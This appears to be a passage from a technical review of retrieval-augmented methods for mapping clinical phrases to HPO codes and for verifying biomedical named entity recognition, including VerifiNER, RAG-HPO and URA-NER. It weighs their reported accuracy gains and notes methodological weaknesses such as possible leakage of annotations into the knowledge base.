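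The researchers then compared three approaches:

1. BioBERT, an encoder trained on biomedical text, embedded each phrase and every HPO name and synonym, about 30,000 in all. The program chose the name with the highest cosine similarity.
2. A language model received only the phrase and returned an HPO term with its code.
3. The language model received the phrase with the 20 nearest names from BioBERT and their codes, and chose one.

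An answer counted as correct only if the term meant the same as the phrase and the code was right.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BioBERT's nearest name | 69 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 51 |
| GPT-4o alone | 62 |
| GPT-3.5 choosing from 20 candidates | 88 |
| GPT-4o choosing from 20 candidates | 85 |

The search and the model made different mistakes. For "absent ankle jerks", the search ranked "Absent knee jerk reflex" (similarity 0.96) just above the correct term, "Absent ankle reflexes" (0.95). Both terms describe a missing leg reflex, and the difference between ankle and knee had little effect on the score. GPT-3.5 chose the correct term from the list. BioBERT matched "pale fundi", which means the back of the eye is pale, to "Pale eyelashes", while GPT-3.5 chose "Depigmented fundus".

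Without the list, the models usually named the right term or one close to it but gave the wrong code. With the list, they could look up the code and use their own judgement to tell entries apart, such as those for the ankle and the knee.

GPT-4o answered each phrase once in both conditions, so its 23-point gain can't come from reviewing an earlier answer. The main difference between the prompts was the candidate list, which both supplied codes and narrowed the choice to 20 names. The study does not separate these two effects. The researchers could have done so by having the model name a term freely and then looking up the code for that name.

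The slightly better result for GPT-3.5 is probably weak evidence of how the two models compare, because GPT-3.5 had extracted the phrases and the experts who decided whether a term was equivalent also saw GPT-3.5's judgment. The accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated for every method, since the expert had removed the phrases that seemed hardest to match.

GPT-4o's results in the two studies, 62% here and 8.8% for official HPO names, probably differ because the studies chose different terms. The first figure covers signs that appear in descriptions of known diseases, while the second covers the whole ontology, including thousands of rarely used terms. *Balanced Benchmarking of Zero-Shot and RAG Approaches for Biomedical Term Normalization* (Do, Obafemi-Ajayi and Hier, 2025) supports this explanation. In its test, which used a controlled mix of common and rare terms, retrieval helped GPT-4o,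 Llama 3.3 and the smaller Phi-4 most on the rare ones.

### Results with other and newer models

Other researchers have found similar gains on whole documents, where the model must also find the symptoms. Garcia, Westerfield and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Automated Deep Phenotyping Through Large Language Models Using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built RAG-HPO, which extracts phrases from a case report, accepts those that match a known phrase, and runs an embedding search for the rest. For each of these, the model receives the 20 nearest entries and the original sentence, and picks a term. With Llama-3 70B, F1 was 12 without retrieval and 80 with it.

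Larsen, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction of Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) Concepts from Clinical Notes*, repeated the comparison with five newer models. Each model read clinical notes and returned HPO terms, either from memory or with a search tool that returned up to 15 HPO entries per query. With the tool, average F1 rose from 46 to 72, and precision from 56% to 90%. The share of mapping errors, in which the model found a real symptom but gave it a wrong or non-existent code, fell from 40.9% to 7.8%.

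| Model | F1 from memory | F1 with HPO search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 62 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 78 |
| Grok 4.1 | 36 | 76 |
| Qwen3 30B | 11 | 50 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's mapping errors fell from 19.2% to 0.04%. A better model therefore still needs a lookup, but it can use it more reliably.

The study used only four notes, all synthetic. The researchers ran each model at least 50 times on every note in each condition, which shows how much the answers vary between runs but not how well the result would hold for other patients. The models with the search tool also had more chances to reconsider their answers, and no condition gave models extra steps without the database. Even so, these extra chances are unlikely to explain most of the fall in mapping errors, because without the database the models would still be recalling codes from memory.

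The most recent test uses stronger models but doesn't include a comparison without retrieval. *OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined seven datasets into a set of 13,390 phrases with known HPO codes. An OpenAI embedding model ranked the right term first for 80.8% of them. Training the search on HPO's own synonyms raised this to 82.6%. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose among the top 20 candidates, using their names, synonyms and definitions, accuracy reached 86.7%.

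The model's choice thus added about four points, compared with 16 to 19 points over BioBERT's nearest name in the earlier phenotype study. The datasets differ, but a better search leaves the model fewer mistakes to correct and needs to return fewer candidates. In the phenotype study, accuracy kept improving until the list had 20 names, whereas Song and colleagues found no significant difference between three candidates and 20.

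Changing the language model had little effect. On a sample of 2,100 phrases, accuracy was 88.6% with Claude Opus 5, 87.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.5% with the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash. The wording of the phrase mattered far more. Accuracy was 99.9% for phrases identical to an HPO name or synonym, but 58.1% for phrases that shared no words with any name for the right term, such as descriptions in a doctor's own words.

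### Real codes for the wrong concept

A program can rule out non-existent codes by numbering the candidates, asking the model for a number and filling in the matching code. Telling the model to choose a code from the list is less reliable, because the model still writes the code and can get it wrong. RAG-HPO relied on such an instruction, and seven of its 1,624 answers still contained non-existent codes.

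Restricting the choice does not make the answer correct. The share of correct answers is

share of lists that contain the right entry × share of those lists from which the model picks it.

If the search finds the right entry 90% of the time and the model then picks it 95% of the time, 85.5% of the codes are correct. The other 14.5% are real codes for the wrong concept. A better model can raise only the 95%, because it cannot choose an entry that the search did not return.

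Of RAG-HPO's 256 incorrect answers, 163 were related to the right term in the ontology, for example as a broader term, and 86 were unrelated. For "healed tongue lacerations", the system chose "Glossitis", an inflammation of the tongue, when "Intraoral laceration" would have been a better fit. Garcia and colleagues note that when the search returns only unrelated entries, a model that has to choose one can give a nonsensical answer.

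Other systems also commonly give answers that are too general. *Automatic genetic phenotype normalization from dysmorphology physical examinations* (2025) examined 105 errors by the winning system in a competition to assign HPO codes to doctors' observations. In 45 of them, the system found some or all of the right words but assigned the wrong term. The most common kind of error overall, with 21 cases, was assigning a broader term than the annotators had chosen. A broader term may be enough to group patients by organ system but too vague to help identify a rare disease.

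Song and colleagues tried to correct these errors with the ontology's hierarchy. When the search and the model chose different but closely related terms, the researchers showed the model how the terms were related and had it choose again. This changed the match for "lack of sleep features" from "Sleep disturbance" to the correct "Insomnia", but it raised accuracy over the whole test by only 0.1 points. Because the model got both new evidence and a second chance to answer, even that gain may not be due to the hierarchy.

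Forcing a choice can also make errors harder to notice. A made-up code such as HP:9999999 fails the first database lookup, but the wrong code for glossitis passes both that lookup and a check that its name and code match. A verifier has to compare the entry's meaning with the original sentence to catch that error, and it must be able to answer that none of the candidates fits.

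## Correcting spans and types against a knowledge base

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) designed VerifiNER for biomedical text. It retrieves entries from UMLS and uses GPT-3.5 to compare them with the original sentence. VerifiNER can reject all the entries if none fits, and it can replace a wrong span or type, which the yes/no checks in GPT-NER and EL4NER cannot do. Researchers building newer verifiers, such as FETA, compare their results with VerifiNER's.

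In one sentence, an encoder labelled the protein "NF-kappa B" as RNA. The UMLS entry gives its type as "Amino Acid, Peptide, or Protein", which shows that the label is wrong. Span errors are harder to correct than type errors like this one because a wrong span can have an entry too, so VerifiNER also looks up the words around the prediction.

### The procedure

Kim and colleagues first measured how far wrong spans were from the right ones. More than 80% of predictions that overlapped a true entity differed from it in length by at most two tokens (a token is roughly a word). The right span should therefore usually be close by, and the method searches for it in four steps.

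1. A program extends the predicted span by α tokens on each side. It lists every run of consecutive tokens in this window that overlaps the prediction.
2. It looks up each of these candidates in UMLS and discards those without an entry.
3. For each remaining candidate, GPT-3.5 receives the definition and type from UMLS. It writes a short explanation of what they imply, which the paper calls evidence, and assigns one of the dataset's types or "None".
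4. GPT-3.5 receives the sentence with the candidates and their evidence, reasons about them and chooses one. The program repeats this step several times and keeps the most common answer.

The span is corrected before the type because a longer span can name a different kind of thing. For example, "PEBP2" is a protein, but "PEBP2 site" is a stretch of DNA.

If the prediction has n tokens, the first step produces

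(n + 2α)(n + 2α + 1) / 2 − α(α + 1)

candidates. The first term counts all runs of tokens in the window, and the second subtracts those that lie entirely to one side of the prediction. A two-token prediction has eight candidates when α is 1 and 15 when α is 2. Kim and colleagues do not state which value they used.

In the main example, the text contains "aldosterone from human mononuclear leukocytes". Mononuclear leukocytes are a kind of white blood cell, but the extractor marked "human mononuclear" as a protein. With α at 1, the window is "from human mononuclear leukocytes". UMLS has no entry for "human mononuclear", so the original prediction is discarded, but it has entries for four other candidates.

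| Candidate | What the lookup returned | Type from GPT-3.5 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| human | A human being; type "human" | None | – |
| mononuclear | Having a single nucleus; type "clinical" | Cell type | 1 |
| mononuclear leukocytes | A type of white blood cell; types "quantitative concept" and "blood cell" | Cell type | 7 |
| human mononuclear leukocytes | White blood cells with a single nucleus; type "cell" | Cell type | 2 |

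The vote corrected both the span and the type. It also made up for a mistake in the third step, where GPT-3.5 had classified the adjective "mononuclear" as a type of cell.

### What the entries leave open

The lookup could not settle the choice between "mononuclear leukocytes" and "human mononuclear leukocytes" because both have entries and both are cells. GPT-3.5 chose the shorter name in one answer for its "generality" and the longer one in another for its "specificity". The majority answer matched the gold annotation, according to an earlier preprint by Kim and colleagues.

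In another GENIA sentence, the extractor marked "lymphocytes", another kind of white blood cell, and the candidates were "lymphocytes" and "human lymphocytes". This time eight of ten answers were the longer name, one was the shorter and one was neither. The gold annotation again matched the majority. The annotators had included "human" here but left it out in the earlier sentence, and no fact about white blood cells explains the difference.

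The prompt for the last step gives GPT-3.5 some help with such choices by including eight worked examples for GENIA and 20 for BC5CDR. In one example the answer is "fulminant hepatitis" rather than "hepatitis", and in another it is "proto-oncogene c-rel" rather than "c-rel". One of GPT-3.5's answers on BC5CDR refers to a guideline of marking the most specific chemical mentions. VerifiNER therefore corrects span errors partly with information about the annotators' habits, which UMLS does not contain.

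In a third example, retrieval returned a wrong entry. The extractor had marked "bupivacaine arrhythmogenicity" as a disease. Bupivacaine is a local anaesthetic, and arrhythmogenicity is the tendency to cause an irregular heartbeat. UMLS had no entry for the whole phrase, so the two words became separate candidates. The evidence for "arrhythmogenicity" described a similarly named but different concept, a congenital disease in which fat and fibrous tissue invade the wall of the heart. This did no harm because nine of ten answers chose "bupivacaine" as a chemical, matching the gold annotation. The definition would have supported the wrong label if the drug had not been among the candidates.

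### Scores before and after

To limit the cost, Kim and colleagues tested VerifiNER on random samples of 500 texts from GENIA, with 1,472 entities, and 100 abstracts from BC5CDR, with 1,831. The GENIA texts are probably single sentences, since they average about three entities each. Two of the three extractors, ConNER and BioBERT, are encoders that the researchers trained on each dataset, and the third, GPT-NER, is prompted. Each cell in the table gives the exact-match score before and after verification.

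| Dataset and extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIA, GPT-NER | 56.44 → 72.37 | 42.15 → 44.95 | 48.26 → 55.46 |
| GENIA, ConNER | 74.13 → 79.07 | 96.69 → 91.82 | 83.92 → 84.97 |
| GENIA, BioBERT | 54.51 → 77.45 | 65.30 → 67.75 | 59.42 → 72.31 |
| BC5CDR, GPT-NER | 79.84 → 91.01 | 47.48 → 46.92 | 59.55 → 61.92 |
| BC5CDR, ConNER | 84.90 → 94.77 | 96.47 → 91.61 | 90.32 → 93.16 |
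| BC5CDR, BioBERT | 79.93 → 94.02 | 95.98 → 91.17 | 87.22 → 92.57 |

F1 rose in all six cases, by 5.3 points on average. Precision rose by 13.2 points on average, and the paper's figure of 20.03% is the average relative gain. Recall fell by 1.6 points on average.

Kim and colleagues also report that the method corrected 52% and 78% of errors. These figures can be roughly checked by using the scores to estimate how many predictions were right and wrong. By this estimate, the number of wrong predictions fell by 28% to 64% on GENIA, depending on the extractor, and by 61% to 76% on BC5CDR. These reductions include predictions that VerifiNER removed rather than corrected.

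The number of correct predictions rose in only two of the six cases, by about 41 for GPT-NER and 36 for BioBERT, both on GENIA. It fell by about 72 for ConNER on GENIA, and by about 10, 89 and 88 for the three extractors on BC5CDR. VerifiNER surely repaired some spans in those four cases too, but it spoiled or deleted more correct predictions than it produced by repair. Most of the improvement in F1 therefore came from fewer wrong predictions, which a check that only deletes predictions can also achieve.

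Verification cut ConNER's predictions on GENIA from about 1,920 to 1,709, and about a third of this net reduction consisted of correct predictions. Removing predictions raises F1 only if the share of correct ones among them is below half the original F1. That limit was 42% here, not far above a third, so F1 rose by just one point.

Revision by GPT-3.5 alone did not produce these gains. When the researchers asked it to revise the marked entities without UMLS, F1 fell in five of the six cases. VerifiNER without its knowledge base also scored below the unverified extractors on GENIA.

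The gains depend on how good the initial extractor is, and GPT-NER was weak in these tests. Xiao and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and obtained an F1 of 68.78 on GENIA, well above the 55.46 that Kim and colleagues reached after verification. Lv, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a newer open model, GLM4-9B, and reached a precision of 81.96 and an F1 of 79.62 on GENIA without any lookup. The test sets differ, and Kim and colleagues simplified GENIA's nested entities, so small differences between these scores mean little. Still, Lv and colleagues' precision is higher than any that VerifiNER reached on GENIA.

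The comparison between VerifiNER and FETA has a similar problem. Shlyk and colleagues probably took their GPT-NER scores on BC5CDR from the VerifiNER paper, because they match its scores after rounding. If their VerifiNER score also comes from that paper and uses GPT-NER as the extractor, FETA's lead of about 17 points mostly reflects GPT-NER's low recall. With ConNER as the extractor, VerifiNER scored 93.16.

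### Translating UMLS types with a fixed table

UMLS gives each entry a type, so a table could translate its types into the dataset's labels without a language model. Kim and colleagues tried this as a baseline, assigning 68 UMLS types to GENIA's five labels, including 27 to protein and 18 to DNA, and 28 types to BC5CDR's two. F1 fell in all six cases, by 13 to 39 points.

The knowledge base's types do not match GENIA's labels well. An entry can have several types, and one of those for "mononuclear leukocytes" is "quantitative concept", which is irrelevant. A fixed table that maps types to labels has no way to identify it as irrelevant, whereas a model can use the definition to work out that the entry describes a white blood cell. GENIA also separates cell types from cell lines, which are cells that a laboratory keeps growing, and a general type such as "cell" does not show which label applies.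 Because the table ignores the sentence, it always gives a name the same label, even where the writer uses it for a gene in one place and a protein in another.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a reasoning step has to connect the retrieved facts to the labels. That is probably right, but the baseline seems to have had another weakness. For ConNER on GENIA, recall stayed at 94.50 while precision fell from 74.13 to 43.62, which implies that the number of predictions grew from about 1,920 to almost 3,200. The baseline apparently returned several entities for one prediction because it had no vote to choose among them. Some of the loss in precision may therefore come from the missing vote, and the experiment does not show how a fixed table would perform if the model had chosen the span first.

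### Errors within reach

Kim and colleagues counted each extractor's errors on GENIA before verification. The table gives them as percentages of all errors. The paper prints 36% for GPT-NER in the last row, but this appears to be a mistake.

| Error | ConNER | BioBERT | GPT-NER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type only | 10.9 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Wrong span only | 32.8 | 33.6 | 11.7 |
| Wrong type and span | 8.5 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
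| Spurious mention | 38.9 | 22.2 | 15.1 |
| True entity not found | 8.9 | 38.9 | 64 |

The paper almost certainly swaps two figures when it reports that wrong predictions make up 64% of GPT-NER's errors and missed entities make up 36%. The four kinds of wrong prediction add up to 36%, and the precision and recall in the results imply the same share, with about 479 wrong predictions and 852 missed entities. Kim and colleagues also write that wrong predictions make up "more than one third" of GPT-NER's errors.

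The 64% includes some entities that GPT-NER found but gave the wrong span or type, because exact matching counts these as not found. If each wrong prediction that overlapped a true entity overlapped a different one, entities missed entirely would make up about 43% of GPT-NER's errors. The true share lies between 43% and 64%.

VerifiNER cannot recover entities the extractor missed, because each candidate has to overlap something the extractor predicted. Even if it removed every spurious mention and corrected every other wrong prediction while leaving correct ones unchanged, GPT-NER's F1 on GENIA would reach only about 76, because about 575 entities would still be missing. In practice, F1 reached 55.

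A UMLS entry can most directly resolve errors where only the type is wrong, but these are a small share of the errors for all three extractors. Wrong spans are far more common, making up about a third of all errors for the two encoders. For these errors, UMLS often has entries for both the correct and the incorrect span.

The window may also sometimes be too narrow. Lv and colleagues found that only about half of their fine-tuned model's span errors were within two tokens of the correct span, compared with more than 80% for the extractors in Kim and colleagues' study. A larger α would cover more of these errors, but the number of candidates grows roughly with the square of α, and each candidate found in UMLS needs a model call.

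To catch span errors, Lv and colleagues moved the boundaries of labelled entities by one or two tokens, or changed their types, and trained a model to tell the altered entities from the originals. The resulting filter learns the annotators' conventions from labelled text and uses no outside source. It can reject a span such as "human mononuclear" but cannot replace it.

### Adding the annotators' entities to the knowledge base

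The second step of VerifiNER discards every candidate that has no entry in the knowledge base, so it rejects true entities that are missing there even when the extractor identified them correctly. Kim and colleagues assume that the knowledge base contains every gold entity, and they describe in an appendix how they came close to this. They first searched UMLS for all candidate spans. For entities that UMLS did not contain, they searched the annotated entities in GENIA and BC5CDR and added those to the knowledge base. The resulting knowledge base covered more than 90% of the gold entities. They do not report how many UMLS covered alone.

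When annotated phrases are added to the knowledge base, the lookup partly tests whether annotators have marked a phrase before, which can favour the correct span. Suppose the model predicts "promoter" in the sentence about PU.1, and UMLS has entries for "CD11b" and "promoter" but not for "CD11b promoter". With UMLS alone, the second step would discard the correct span, "CD11b promoter", and leave the two wrong ones. Once "CD11b promoter" has been added from the annotations, the second step keeps it. A wrong span such as "the CD11b promoter" is not added, because no annotator marked it.

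How much this matters depends on which annotations the researchers used, which the paper leaves unclear. The appendix describes adding entities "from the train set", but its next paragraph describes searching the annotated entities "present in each dataset", which could include the test set, and measuring success by the share of gold entities covered. The earlier preprint by Kim and colleagues describes the same search without mentioning the training set.

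If the added entities came only from training data, the experiment is legitimate, but some of the gain comes from the labelled data rather than UMLS. GPT-NER would benefit most from this, because it was given only a few labelled examples. If the added entities included test annotations, the verifier had access to part of the answers, and its scores would be a poor guide to its performance on new text.

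Kim and colleagues defend the setting as fair because the program does not give GPT-3.5 the added entity as the answer. The list also contains other spans, and the model has to choose among them. This is true, and the vote over "mononuclear leukocytes" shows that it can be a real choice. But the defence covers only this last step. By then, the added entries have already ensured that the list includes the right span and leaves out many of its wrong neighbours.

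They also argue that VerifiNER does not need a complete knowledge base because it works whenever the entity being checked has an entry. But a team applying it to new text will not know in advance which entities have entries, and the main results do not include F1 scores with only UMLS available.

One printed example suggests that labels may have entered the knowledge base along with the names. The field for retrieved knowledge is blank for both "lymphocytes" and "human lymphocytes", yet GPT-3.5's explanation gives their semantic type as "cell_type", which is GENIA's label. The UMLS type is "Cell", as the paper's prompt shows for another white blood cell. This is weak evidence, because the model may just have translated "Cell" into "cell_type". The GENIA prompt also has an instruction for GPT-3.5 to use the context or its own knowledge when an entry has neither a definition nor a type, so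 some of the "knowledge-grounded" evidence may come from the model's memory.

In three of the six cases, the extractor had found more than 95% of the true entities, but recall fell to between 91% and 92% after verification. These figures are consistent with a knowledge base that covers a little over 90% of entities, which would limit recall to about that level, although wrong votes may explain some of the loss. The limit would be lower with UMLS alone.

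### Extractors with other or less training data

Kim and colleagues also tested VerifiNER on extractors whose training data did not match the test data. They split the training set into subsets with different proportions of each entity type, and in another test trained the extractor on the other dataset. The table shows the results for BioBERT on GENIA.

| BioBERT's training data | F1 before | Precision after | Recall after | F1 after |
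|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of GENIA's training set | 59.42 | 77.45 | 67.75 | 72.31 |
| First subset of GENIA | 45.68 | 78.91 | 69.68 | 74.01 |
| Second subset of GENIA | 15.62 | 78.27 | 38.77 | 51.85 |
| BC5CDR | – | 66.49 | 87.25 | 75.47 |

On GENIA, precision after verification was between 77 and 79 with every training set, although F1 before verification ranged from 16 to 59. On BC5CDR, BioBERT's precision after verification was similarly stable, at 93 to 94 with the full training set and both subsets. The verifier and its knowledge base seem to determine precision, while recall depends mainly on how many true entities the extractor's spans at least partly overlapped.

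ConNER, the better extractor, gained much less. Trained on the first subset of each dataset, it improved from 80.26 to 81.48 on GENIA and from 85.28 to 89.63 on BC5CDR.

In the last row of the table, a BioBERT model trained on BC5CDR, which contains only chemicals and diseases, scored higher after verification than one trained on GENIA, even though it had never seen GENIA's labels. This happened because of how Kim and colleagues prepared its predictions. An encoder labels most words as not belonging to any entity. They kept that label only for the 10% of such words where the model was most confident, and forced it to treat the rest as entities. VerifiNER therefore received almost the whole text as predictions and did most of the extraction itself, by looking up phrases and choosing among those it found.

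This suggests a way to avoid omissions. If the extractor marks nearly every phrase, the verifier can recover entities that an extractor that marks fewer phrases would miss. But this approach also makes the result depend heavily on the contents of the knowledge base. The right phrases are much easier to find when the knowledge base includes phrases that annotators marked in the same dataset. The score of 75.47 is therefore poor evidence that VerifiNER would work as well in a field without annotated text.

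The same reservation applies to the tests with scarce data. The researchers trained the encoders on random samples of 5% to 100% of the training set, and VerifiNER helped more as the sample shrank. They present VerifiNER as a remedy for fields with few labelled texts. However, the appendix does not describe a smaller knowledge base for these tests. If the knowledge base still held entities from the full training set, VerifiNER checked an encoder trained on 5% of the labels against entities from all of them, which a team with only that 5% could not do.

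## Verifying with definitions and encyclopedia text

VerifiNER discards every candidate that has no entry in its knowledge base. Several other systems give the model text about each entity, such as a definition or part of a Wikipedia article, and let it revise its answer. These systems can keep a correct prediction even when the entity has no article. They differ in how they choose the text and in which parts of the answer the model may change.

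### Revising an answer with definitions

Munnangi, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Definition Augmentation of LLMs for Biomedical NER*, tested an early version with three steps:

1. The model extracts entities from the text.
2. SciSpaCy, a software package for biomedical text, finds medical concepts in the same text and links them to UMLS, which supplies their definitions.
3. The model receives the definitions and revises its answer. It may remove entities, add new ones or change their types.

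The definitions cover the extracted entities and any other concepts SciSpaCy found. Definitions of extracted entities can show that a prediction is wrong, and definitions of the other concepts can point to entities the model missed. Leaving out the definitions of the other concepts reduced the gains.

To limit the cost, the researchers tested 100 texts from each of six datasets. Three cover chemicals, proteins and diseases, including BC5CDR and NCBI, which consists of abstracts with labelled diseases. MedMentions labels biomedical concepts of every kind. PICO labels the patients, treatments and outcomes in clinical trial reports, and CHIA labels the criteria for joining a trial.

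They also compared asking for the revision in a single prompt with all the definitions and in a series of prompts, each with one definition and one entity to correct. The table shows the average F1 gain in points across the six datasets when the models had no labelled examples.

| Model | One prompt with all definitions | One definition at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
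| Llama 2 70B | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 needed the slower method, which takes many more model calls. When the models revised their answers one entity at a time without definitions, the answers did not improve overall.

The paper's main figure is an average relative gain of 15% for GPT-4 with a single prompt. This average is high partly because scores on PICO and CHIA started very low. On PICO, a rise in F1 from 7.29 to 9.24 counts as a 27% gain. The average relative gain on the other four datasets was about 9%. The low scores on PICO and CHIA are partly due to strict matching. When the researchers reread 100 sentences with errors from each of the two datasets, they judged that 51% of the predictions marked wrong on PICO and 30% of those on CHIA were correct.

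GPT-4 still benefited from definitions on five of the six datasets when its prompt also included five labelled examples. It gained between 3.9 and 5.4 points on four datasets and 1.3 on CHIA, but lost 1.1 on PICO. GPT-3.5 gained at most 1.6 points on any dataset. The Llama 2 results are unreliable because its scores for five examples with definitions are identical, on all six datasets, to scores printed elsewhere in the paper for five examples without definitions.

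### What the definitions corrected

For each of four datasets, Munnangi and colleagues sampled 50 texts in which the revision had fixed an error. The fix removed a spurious entity in 72% of cases on BC5CDR and 82% on NCBI. On MedMentions, 84% of the fixes added a missing entity.

Span errors were harder to fix. They made up 38.5% of the errors in a sample of initial answers on MedMentions, but none of the sampled fixes. On NCBI, they made up 19% of the errors and 6% of the fixes. The samples are small, but the pattern fits a problem seen in VerifiNER, where UMLS entries often did not determine which span to choose.

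To test whether the content of the definitions mattered, the researchers replaced them with less relevant ones, using GPT-4 on BC5CDR and NCBI, and Llama 2 on MedMentions and CHIA. In one version, each concept in the text was paired with a random wrong definition. In others, the definitions were correct but described concepts from a different text or from a different kind of document. F1 fell as the definitions became less relevant, and irrelevant ones gave little or no gain over the initial answer. A longer prompt and a second chance to answer therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

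Definitions of entities from other texts still helped consistently if some of those entities had the types that the model was looking for. For example, a model could get better at finding diseases in one abstract by reading definitions of diseases that the abstract never mentions. Some of the gain therefore does not depend on facts about the entities under review. Munnangi and colleagues do not know why these definitions help. Perhaps they show what kind of thing counts as a disease, but the researchers also found that adding descriptions of the types to the first prompt usually lowered scores.

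The gain also depended on where the definitions came from. On BC5CDR, GPT-4's F1 rose from 70.9 to 76.2 with definitions from UMLS, a specialist source, and to 72.9 with definitions from Wikidata, a general one. On NCBI, it rose from 54.7 to 60.9 with UMLS and to 57.5 with Wikidata.

### Passages matched to the model's reasons

A Wikipedia article is often too long to show in full, so the verifier has to choose passages from it. Wang, Wu and Jin (2026), in *URA-NER*, choose them by using the model's explanation of its own answer. Their system first extracts spans and then assigns types, with similar labelled sentences in the prompt at both stages. It then checks the result in four steps:

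1. The model explains, in several steps, why it gave each entity its label.
2. A program fetches Wikipedia text about the entity and splits it into passages.
3. For each step of the explanation, an encoder finds the passage with the highest cosine similarity. The program joins these passages in the order of the explanation.
4. The model receives the sentence, the labelled entity and the joined passages, and confirms or changes the prediction.

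In principle, the last step can correct a span as well as a type, but it can't add an entity that the extractor missed.

The main tests used CrossNER, a collection of texts from five fields, with 9 to 17 entity types per field. The system drew its labelled examples from each field's 100 or 200 training sentences. The table shows F1 for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024.

| Model and examples | Science | Politics | Music | Literature | AI | Average |
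|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, one example | 69.6 | 73.6 | 80.0 | 67.3 | 61.7 | 70.4 |
| 14B, one example | 73.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 66.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B, five examples, no Wikipedia check | 73.2 | 75.4 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 65.9 | 72.6 |
| 7B, five examples | 77.8 | 80.4 | 83.4 | 74.6 | 72.8 | 77.8 |
| 14B, five examples | 79.4 | 84.0 | 86.0 | 77.2 | 74.6 | 80.2 |

With five examples, the 14B model scored higher in every field than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that had ten examples but no check. On CoNLL2003, the 7B and 14B models scored 85.6 and 87.0, below the 90.9 that GPT-NER reached with GPT-3.

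The Wikipedia check raised the 7B model's average on CrossNER by 5.2 points. The comparison removes the passages and the second look together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Adding the check to DeepSeek-R1 with one example raised the average by 2.7 points. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the larger model's broader knowledge, which seems reasonable, although the two tests used different numbers of examples.

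### Whether matched passages can confirm a mistake

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes confirmation bias in how language models interpret evidence from confirmation bias in how they select it. URA-NER is vulnerable to the second kind because the model's own reasons determine which passages it receives.

Suppose a model wrongly labels "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location and explains that the Permian Basin is an oil-producing region. The closest retrieved passages would describe the region accurately, so the model would probably confirm the label.

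Matching passages to a model's reason can help correct a false reason, because cosine similarity finds passages on the same topic whether or not they support it. For example, if a model labels LPA1 as a chemical on the grounds that it is a lipid, the closest passage may describe LPA1 as a receptor that binds a lipid. Matching is less likely to find a relevant fact that the reason leaves out.

Confirming a label leaves F1 unchanged, so the five-point gain means that the model corrected considerably more predictions than it spoiled. However, Wang and colleagues do not report how many correct labels the model changed to wrong ones or how many wrong labels it confirmed. They also did not compare passages matched to the model's reasons with passages chosen another way.

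Shuffling the same passages at random lowered the 7B model's average on CrossNER by 2.0 points and made its scores vary more between runs. About two of the five points therefore came from presenting the facts in the order of the model's explanation. The ordered text may be easier to follow, but the result also means that the model's decision depends partly on how well the evidence fits its argument, which could make a wrong argument more convincing too.

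Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested a similar risk in fact-checking. In the system they studied, Llama 3.1 8B writes an imaginary article about a claim, and a program searches for real text that resembles the article. The researchers asked for articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides. For the claim that Sean Connery sent Steve Jobs a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial, the model wrote one article citing a biography as support and another calling the story a myth.

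The slant of the article changed the evidence considerably. On average, only 42% of the documents found by searches based on either supporting or refuting articles were found by both. Yet the final verdicts on the 500 claims changed little. With supporting articles, the share of claims rated as supported rose from 28.4% to 32.4%. With the other two kinds of article, no verdict category changed by more than 0.8 points.

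This is only mildly reassuring for URA-NER. The percentages are net changes, so verdicts on individual claims may have changed in both directions and cancelled out. The system's score also fell slightly, from 0.518 to 0.48 with supporting articles and 0.49 with refuting ones. The slant came from the researchers' instructions, whereas in URA-NER it comes from the model's own belief about the entity, which the model probably still holds when it reads the passages.

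One possible remedy is to search for evidence on both sides. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), a model generates an argument that a claim is true, then one that it is false. If the model is confident but its arguments are inconsistent, the system searches for evidence on the points where they conflict most. An entity verifier could similarly prompt a model for the best argument for "chemical" and for "protein", then retrieve passages for both.

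### Asking only what the entity is

Another way to avoid this bias is to leave the model's reasons out of the query. *Handling Missing Entities in Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this with IRRA, a system that needs no labelled examples from the field it is applied to.

IRRA starts with an extractor based on Llama3-8B. A second extractor, trained on cases where the first one made mistakes, then adds entities that the first one missed. For each entity, IRRA searches a text collection with the question "What is [entity]" and retrieves the 20 passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Another model reads the question together with each passage and picks the best passage. Finally, an ordinary Llama3-8B receives the original sentence, the passage and the list of types, and chooses a type for the entity, but it cannot change the entity's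 span.

The table shows the averages for CrossNER.

| Extractors | Type correction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | None | 54.0 | 49.1 | 50.8 |
| Both | None | 49.5 | 69.4 | 57.4 |
| First only | With a retrieved passage | 72.8 | 53.6 | 61.3 |
| Both | With a retrieved passage | 68.5 | 63.4 | 65.7 |

With both extractors, type correction raised precision by 19 points but lowered recall by six. Cai and colleagues suggest that the second extractor finds harder entities, and that the model is more likely to replace their correct types with wrong ones.

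Judging by precision and recall, the number of predictions also fell by about a third. The extractors may list an entity under several types, while the correction step returns only one, so much of the gain in precision could come from having to choose one type. The passage seems to have helped the model choose, since F1 was only 61.2 when the model received annotation guidelines instead.

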